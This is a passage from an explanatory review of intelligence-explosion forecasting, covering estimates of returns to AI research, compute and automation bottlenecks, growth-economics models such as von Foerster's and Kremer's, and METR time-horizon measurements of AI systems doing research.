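After three doublings the cases are only months apart, and a noisy measurement might not distinguish them. After nine, the accelerating case has taken less than a year and a half and the fading case almost nine years. The equation for the accelerating case reaches infinity less than two months later. By the ninth doubling in the fading case, the growth rate has fallen to about 15 per cent of its starting value.

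The 17-month estimate depends on the separate values of λ and β, and Ho and Whitfill describe a λ above 1, like the one used here, as unrealistic. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, when one would expect some duplicated effort. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is more reliable than either value alone. If we keep the ratio the same but lower λ to 1, β becomes 0.72 and the model still produces an explosion, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

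The example is cautious, however, in starting from the present pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, each day. If a researcher's day of work takes about half a million tokens, that would equal the work of some 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, full automation might greatly speed up progress even before the feedback loop completed its first cycle.

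### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. When both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Ho and Whitfill, who published their estimates with the research group Epoch AI, used the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort. The table also includes two other estimates. The one for computer chess comes from Ege Erdil and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli cites, and the last is Tadepalli's own. Ho and Whitfill's intervals are 90 per cent, and the others are 95 per cent.

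| Field or measure | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

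Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes a fading loop. Even that interval reflects only statistical uncertainty. Paper counts are a weak proxy for research effort, because researchers borrow ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections that owe much to work on computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

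They also tried a second method that avoids counting papers. They estimated OpenAI's continuously compounded yearly growth rates since late 2022 as 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew at about 1.15, and r is about 0.96. This method has the opposite gap because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

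Other errors could make the estimates of r too high or too low. The estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some software improvements, such as the Transformer, give large gains only in big training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower if computing power stops growing, which is the situation that a software-driven explosion requires. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise r. Most estimates also use the efficiency of training AI, but the efficiency of running it determines how many AI researchers there can be, and nobody yet knows whether the returns are the same for both.

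The evidence therefore makes it quite plausible that r is above 1, but not much more likely than not. It also applies to a world where only the difficulty of finding new ideas slows research.

### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on this difficulty. It found that fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, which means β in the equation is clearly above zero. People often take this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's comparison to an overfished pond relies on the same pattern.

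But r can be above 1 even when β is above zero. In the chip industry, the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites is a little over four doublings. Over roughly the same decades, the number of transistors on the best chips doubled more than twenty times. That is about five or six doublings of output for each doubling of effort, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Growth did not explode because people did the research and their number grew slowly. Bloom's measure of effort also counts spending on equipment, so a figure for labour alone would be lower. Still, a field can have a high r even as ideas get harder to find, and whether its growth explodes depends on whether its products can do the research.

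### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computers both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of computers is fixed, millions of new AI researchers might have to wait to use them. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Careful researchers might learn more from a few small tests, or they might learn nothing without a large one.

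Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with an "elasticity of substitution". A value above 1 means that labour and computing power can stand in for each other fairly easily, and a value near zero means that each is useless without more of the other. The condition for an explosion changes with it:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software-driven explosion |
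|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (1 − γ) is greater than β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

If the last condition held, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion unaided. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of computers almost certainly prevents endless acceleration.

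Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then tried a different model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

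An explosion is therefore possible under one version but not the other, and the data don't show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio, reported for OpenAI in 2024, to all four companies in every year. As they point out, this is nearly the same as assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

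There is more direct evidence on each side. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports research at the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might discover better methods of prediction.

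The middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1, is enough to reverse the earlier conclusion. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's budget that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the cost of research. If so, only a third of λ counts when labour grows alone, which divides every estimate of r by three. Even the figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

Even with a bottleneck, software can improve a lot in a short time. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers an elasticity slightly below 1. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the pace, so the advantage would be gone after about five doublings. Those doublings would take less than five months,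 compared with almost two years at today's pace. The loop would not sustain itself, but people would still have very little time to react.

### Tasks that resist automation

The basic equation assumes that AI already does all of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and treats research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do. Better AI can do more of these tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and can get more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. Each has its own returns, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce never grows.

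Thorstad's bottleneck argument limits the speedup of a process to tenfold when a tenth of the work stays at its old speed. This assumes that no amount of one task can make up for too little of another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli's model assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. Both limits rise as the human share of the tasks shrinks, so an explosion does not require AI to automate every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

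Tadepalli estimates how fast the remaining human work shrinks from the growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. He calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of that work. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that AI takes over research tasks in order of length. It would be too optimistic if AI still could not do some short tasks, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing, for reasons unrelated to their length.

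Efficiency is the tighter constraint. Its returns are 1.07, which means that doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required minimum of 2. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published estimates. Measuring how fast efficiency improves more accurately would settle more of the question than better measurements of everything else in the model combined. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot be used to determine whether either need would stop an explosion.

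In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the feedback loop to other industries. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. When they simulated full automation of software research with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, the model reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. But as Chan and colleagues observe, nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

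Adding more loops makes acceleration more likely, but the added loops are slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates that the software loop is about 50 per cent likely to sustain acceleration by itself, the loop through better chip designs about 65 per cent likely, and the loop through chip production about 80 per cent likely. These estimates are based on qualitative arguments, not on a model fitted to data.

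Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to test whether partial automation is already enough to make progress accelerate by itself. They draw the process as a network in which each arrow shows how strongly one quantity affects another. The strength of a loop is the product of the arrows along it, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Applied to the basic equation, this rule again gives the condition that λ is greater than β. The advantage of the network is that a bottleneck appears as one weakening arrow, which researchers can try to measure. The authors calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough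 estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent, which is below that threshold, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

### Long training runs and work that cannot be divided

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues identify training runs as the most important of these, since a run can now last three months or more. This is hard to reconcile with their worked example, in which the third doubling of software quality takes about 2.6 months and the ninth only two weeks. Quality would have to double several times before a single training run finished.

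Developers can avoid part of the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far these methods can go. Developers could also choose shorter training runs, but would give up some of the ability that a longer run produces.

The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell, an economist who works with the organisation, finds this implausible because some discoveries have to come before others. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with an extreme case: infinitely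 many Alec Radfords could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Economists developed the equation for economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not apply to a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

### Why generation time matters

Ord's paper shows how delays change the mathematics. In the feedback equation, improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, and a better system helps only once someone has finished and deployed it. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time".

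Suppose that each generation of AI adds the square of its current ability. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if each generation takes a year, ability is still finite in every year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year because it assumes that each improvement takes no time to feed into the next.

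A singularity is possible in steps only if infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ord proves that this requires two things, and that together they are enough:

1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition.
2. Ability must grow beyond every limit as the generations go on.

Solomonoff's example meets the first condition, because its generations add up to four years. Generations that merely shrink towards zero are not enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, and there is no singularity however much each generation improves. Moravec, who refined Solomonoff's model, found the same kind of threshold. The second condition is weaker, because the gains can get smaller from one generation to the next as long as they still add up to infinity.

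If we add fixed three-month generations to Chan and colleagues' worked example, each generation's gain depends on the software available when it began. After 18 months, software in this stepped version is about 18 times as good as at the start, while in the continuous version it is about 1,900 times as good and a month away from infinity. The stepped version passes 512 times its starting level during the tenth generation, before month 30, which is about a year later than the continuous version. It keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity, so it has no singularity.

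Ord thinks it very unlikely that engineers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a new way to print chips takes decades, better initial training takes months, and better "scaffolds", the programs that organise a model's work, can take seconds. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains if the slow parts stayed the same. He concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a singularity is the default form of an explosion. The standard equation rules this out, because in it any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

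Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity. His r is the whole exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the worked example both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's r would be 1.5.

In Ord's analysis, whether a model has a singularity depends on its behaviour over its whole future, so returns above 1 over a few years are only modest evidence that they will stay above 1. The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI system makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its success rate only reaches 100 per cent, and it may still be unable to do other kinds of work.

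Ord thinks an explosion without a singularity might pass through several phases. Progress would first be exponential at the speed of human research. It would then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once that time could fall no further. Finally, it would level off near some limit of data, hardware or design. Ord stresses that none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

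## Long-run trends and the economics of explosive growth

AI systems have only just begun to help with AI research, so nobody can fit the feedback equation to a long run of data. Records of population and economic output go back thousands of years, though the oldest are little better than guesses. For most of that time both grew faster as they grew larger, as a research loop with returns above 1 does.

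### The population formula that ran to infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted one formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. Because the exponent is close to 1, the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, much as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own design.

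Von Foerster and his colleagues expected this because people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The formula typically differed from historical estimates by only 7 per cent. The three also calculated that Napoleon, with the figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite.

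The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion. It gives 16.9 billion for 2016, more than twice the actual population of about 7.5 billion. Yet it had worked well for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, was slightly above the formula's figure. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

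The growth rate diverged from the formula long before the population did, so anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure some thirty years late. The biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The peak was about 2 per cent a year, when the formula required only 1.5 per cent. The formula required 2.1 per cent by 1980 and 9 per cent by 2016, but actual growth kept slowing.

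Falling fertility caused the break. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that populations had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents had more of them. When more children survived, families chose to have fewer, and contraception and city life reinforced the change. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had said that a stable population would require a cut of about this size, but they thought achieving it would take a deliberate control mechanism. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

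### Population, ideas and growth modes

The economist Michael Kremer gave the acceleration an economic explanation in 1993. His basic model has three steps:

1. Each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
3. The population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence, so it rises in step with technology.

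Together these steps reproduce von Foerster's equation almost exactly. Kremer also tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. In 1500 the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer predicted this order, but the regions differed in many ways besides size. His full model does not predict a doomsday date, because people in it have fewer children once they are rich.

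Robin Hanson, another economist, proposed in 2000 that history consists of separate exponential "modes" of hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Extrapolating from only two transitions, Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. That doubling time depends on his estimate of industrial growth. At a more familiar 3 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and a hundredfold acceleration would cut that to about 12 weeks.

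David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of economic growth to world output since 10,000 BCE. Output in the model almost always goes to infinity, in a median year of 2047. The model gives a range of dates because it includes random shocks, such as plagues, wars and lucky decades, that can push growth off its path. Roodman did not take the infinite output literally. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion ended in a collapse, and he concluded that the human system is unstable rather than bound to rise.

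These models fit similar data but make different predictions. On a smooth curve like Roodman's, growth should already be speeding up, whereas in Hanson's scheme it could stay steady for decades and then jump. The early data are too poor to show which is right. However, world growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. In Kremer's model, this happened because the third step failed, as richer people no longer had more children. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that AI could repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers. If so, the historical record is evidence about what happens when an economy can convert its output into more minds, but it doesn't show that ours is about to regain that ability.

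### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He plots the computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for about a century through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He also plots milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily.

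The milestones are weak evidence. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose own list Kurzweil used, objected that choosing them is largely a matter of judgement. People remember recent events in more detail, so they list as many from the past century as from the ten centuries before it. The gaps between milestones therefore shrink towards the present whatever actually happened, and a historian who compiled such a list in 1900 would have found them shrinking towards 1900.

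Modis also objects that natural growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. This objection applies to the computing data too. Suppose something starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, but can never exceed 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, while a true exponential would have reached 32, and few measurements could distinguish them. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one takes over when the old one slows. That has happened so far in computing, but not in population, where nothing took over when the growth rate began to fall.

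Kurzweil also expected the acceleration to reach the wider economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, which examines his economic claims, quotes a similar forecast that growth would make America's debt look small by 2040. Economic statistics can be used to test whether cheap computing has such effects.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the statistics would look like if rapid progress in computing were about to accelerate the whole economy. He argues that this depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. If it replaces them easily, firms buy more computing as it gets cheaper, computing's share of the economy grows, and overall growth rises towards the growth of computing. If it does not, computing's share of total spending shrinks as its price falls, as happened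 with food. Nordhaus tested American data for signs of easy replacement.

| If a singularity were near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers would spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | No general shift of this kind |
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent | Rising, but about a century away |
| Capital goods would become very cheap | Apart from computers, prices fell slowly |
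| The capital stock would grow faster than output | It was growing slightly slower |
| Information technology would dominate the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth would speed up | It was slowing |

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that two of Nordhaus's tests point to a singularity more than 100 years away and five fail. The results are good evidence that ordinary computing was not moving the economy towards a singularity, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do research, which hardly existed when Nordhaus collected his data. A software-driven explosion could also begin inside a few companies and show up in national statistics only after it was well under way.

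Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revisits Nordhaus's question using current measures of economic impact. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier spending on AI. If it lasted, this would reverse one of the failed tests in Nordhaus's study. But productivity growth also jumped in the late 1990s, when firms adopted the internet, and faded within a decade. Even a doubled rate is only a few per cent a year.

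### The case for 30 per cent a year

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30 per cent. China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods, and by about 15 per cent in single years. The paper sets out three ways in which AI that can replace human workers might raise world growth to twice China's single-year peak.

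The first restores Kremer's loop. Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines but not in workers, so each extra machine adds less. If AI systems can do the work, reinvestment increases both. Erdil and Besiroglu put the returns to research effort for the American economy at about 0.32, far below the 1 that research would need to accelerate by itself. But with reinvestment, even slow technological progress would push growth upwards if doubling all the machines and AI workers together came close to doubling output. More exactly, a 1 per cent increase in these inputs has to raise output by more than 0.68 per cent, and economists usually expect nearly 1 per cent.

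The second does not need better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000, based on one estimate of the brain's computing power and 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. This result is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save everything it produces to grow that fast, under the same formula. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall in cost might take eight years.

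The third is a single large jump in output as AI takes over many tasks within a short time. The size of the jump depends on how much the remaining tasks limit output. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out that progress in some tasks makes the others the bottleneck, so an economy can automate almost everything and still grow slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the size of the jump if AI makes the automated tasks practically free and all other resources move to the remaining tasks. The table applies it to cases they discuss. A lower elasticity of substitution means tighter bottlenecks. The last two columns show average growth if the change takes 15 or 40 years.

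| Tasks AI cannot do | Elasticity | Total rise in output | Over 15 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1/2 | 100 times | 36 per cent a year | 12 per cent a year |
| 10 per cent | 1/3 | 32 times | 26 per cent a year | 9 per cent a year |
| 25 per cent | 1/2 | 16 times | 20 per cent a year | 7 per cent a year |
| 25 per cent | 1/3 | 8 times | 15 per cent a year | 5 per cent a year |

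Only the first row of the table reaches 30 per cent, and only if automation is quick, but even the slowest case has faster growth than today's world economy. Each task that AI takes over is worth more than the last because fewer bottlenecks remain, so if automation proceeded steadily, growth would be slow at first and fastest at the end.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation, slow automation, AI systems too unreliable to use unsupervised, and shortages of land and energy. They judge most of these individually unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Land and energy, for example, leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold even without better efficiency, which is more than 17 years of growth at 30 per cent. There can still be a substantial chance that at least one of the obstacles prevents explosive growth, and they put the odds of widespread automation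 followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in this figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Other economists are moving cautiously in the same direction. *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with strong records. More economists now take extreme disruption into account, though that doesn't mean they expect it.

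### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related argument about technology instead of output. They think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years, even without a software-driven explosion. Their argument starts from the point when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do.

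1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year at most.
2. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5 times. Together these would multiply AI research effort by 25 a year.
3. As a cautious case, suppose that training runs stop growing. Efficiency then improves 2.5 times a year and computing power doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade.
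4. A century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600 times, even allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate each other's work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. They get this figure by dividing growth of 2,400 per cent by growth of 4 per cent, but measured in doublings per year, the ratio is only about 80. Their conclusion depends only on the gap between 600 and ten million, not on this comparison of growth rates.

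That gap remains even under quite pessimistic assumptions about duplicated work. The feedback equation gives the increase in effort needed to make a century of progress in a decade, if effort grows steadily and would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year. With λ at 1, so that twice the effort brings twice the speed, effort must increase about 900 times. With λ at 0.5 it must increase about 27,000 times, and with λ at 0.3 about three million. The rate at ​which ideas get harder to find does not affect these figures, because the same ideas have to be found whether it takes a century or a decade.

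The cautious case rules out an accelerating loop of recursive self-improvement, but it still relies on some self-improvement. It assumes that AI efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold each year for a decade. Because ideas get harder to find, that would take a growing research effort, much of which AI systems would probably have to supply. If efficiency stopped improving, the continued doubling of computing power would still raise research effort about a thousandfold, which is just enough if λ is 1 and far too little if λ is 0.5.

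The larger doubt is about turning research effort into working technology. Researchers need laboratories, materials and time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000 times, which assumes that enough extra thinking can overcome the delay. Thorstad's bottleneck formula implies a stricter limit. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires an average speed-up of ten, so no more than a tenth of the original work can stay at its old pace, however many AI researchers there are. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are human trials that nobody can shorten, even unlimited intelligence would make the process less than twice as fast.

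MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They also expect AI to design far better experiments, learn more from old data, and direct people and eventually robots in running many more trials at once. The point about experiments is persuasive, because today's researchers have neither the time nor the money to plan each one exhaustively. The averaging argument is weaker, because a century's worth of advances in mathematics with little new medicine might count as a century of progress on some index but would not bring the longer lives or new industries that the phrase suggests.

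Building the new technology also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots that make more robots to let industrial output double every few years or even months. As evidence that robots could become cheap, they cite solar panels, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell by about 27 per cent for each doubling of capacity, over almost half a century. Robots could follow the same curve much faster only if factories doubled their production much faster, and people would have to build the first of those factories at human speed.

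## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

If an intelligence explosion began inside a few companies, it would show up late in national statistics. Researchers can look for it earlier by testing what AI systems can do, recording how much of the companies' research the systems do, and measuring whether this speeds up the research. Research speed matters most for the feedback loop and is the hardest of the three to measure.

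### The time horizon

The best-known test comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and it has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, with extra pay for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours.
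2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of the task. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task is two hours long.
3. AI systems attempt the same tasks with no time limit, and fail only by submitting a wrong answer.
4. METR fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

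Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks but only a third of eight-hour tasks. An employer who needs an 80 per cent success rate could rely on it only for tasks of up to an hour.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long the system runs, since the system might finish a four-hour task in minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing a Claude model as able to work for at least 16 hours, although 16 hours is how long a person would need to do the same work.

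| AI system | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

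The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. In the January revision, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates, including Anthropic's, are closer to four months, or eightfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revision, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, and that this shift helps less once reinforcement learning already uses a sizeable share of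 the computing power.

METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond them, at a point that depends on the curve's shape rather than on observed failures. The human timings are also weak, because the original study's eight-hour limit meant that nobody could have timed a 16-hour task from start to finish.

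The problem was already visible below 16 hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. According to a comment quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen, so a curve in which the success rate falls steadily with task length fits these results poorly.

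### Tests closer to AI research

Most of METR's tasks are not AI research, but other tests are closer to it. In CORE-Bench, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing results is useful work for a research assistant, but the original researchers had already chosen the question and found the answer.

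Developers' own test reports show more uneven results. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, but fail most of the complex debugging problems. In optimisation, a system gets a score after every attempt, so it can try thousands of changes and keep the best, but in debugging it has to work out what went wrong before there is any score to improve. Chan and colleagues report that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

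Evidence on research judgement is more limited. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. An automated system has also generated its own ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conferences, and one accepted paper does not show how many failures preceded it.

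Complete projects are a harder test. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses both in taste, meaning coming up with good ideas, and in carrying the ideas out. A fully automated loop would need AI systems that are good at both. Four attempts are too few to give a success rate.

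### Records inside the companies

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's products and research systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures come from software records, so they are fairly objective, but they do not show who decided what to build or whether the extra code was worth having.

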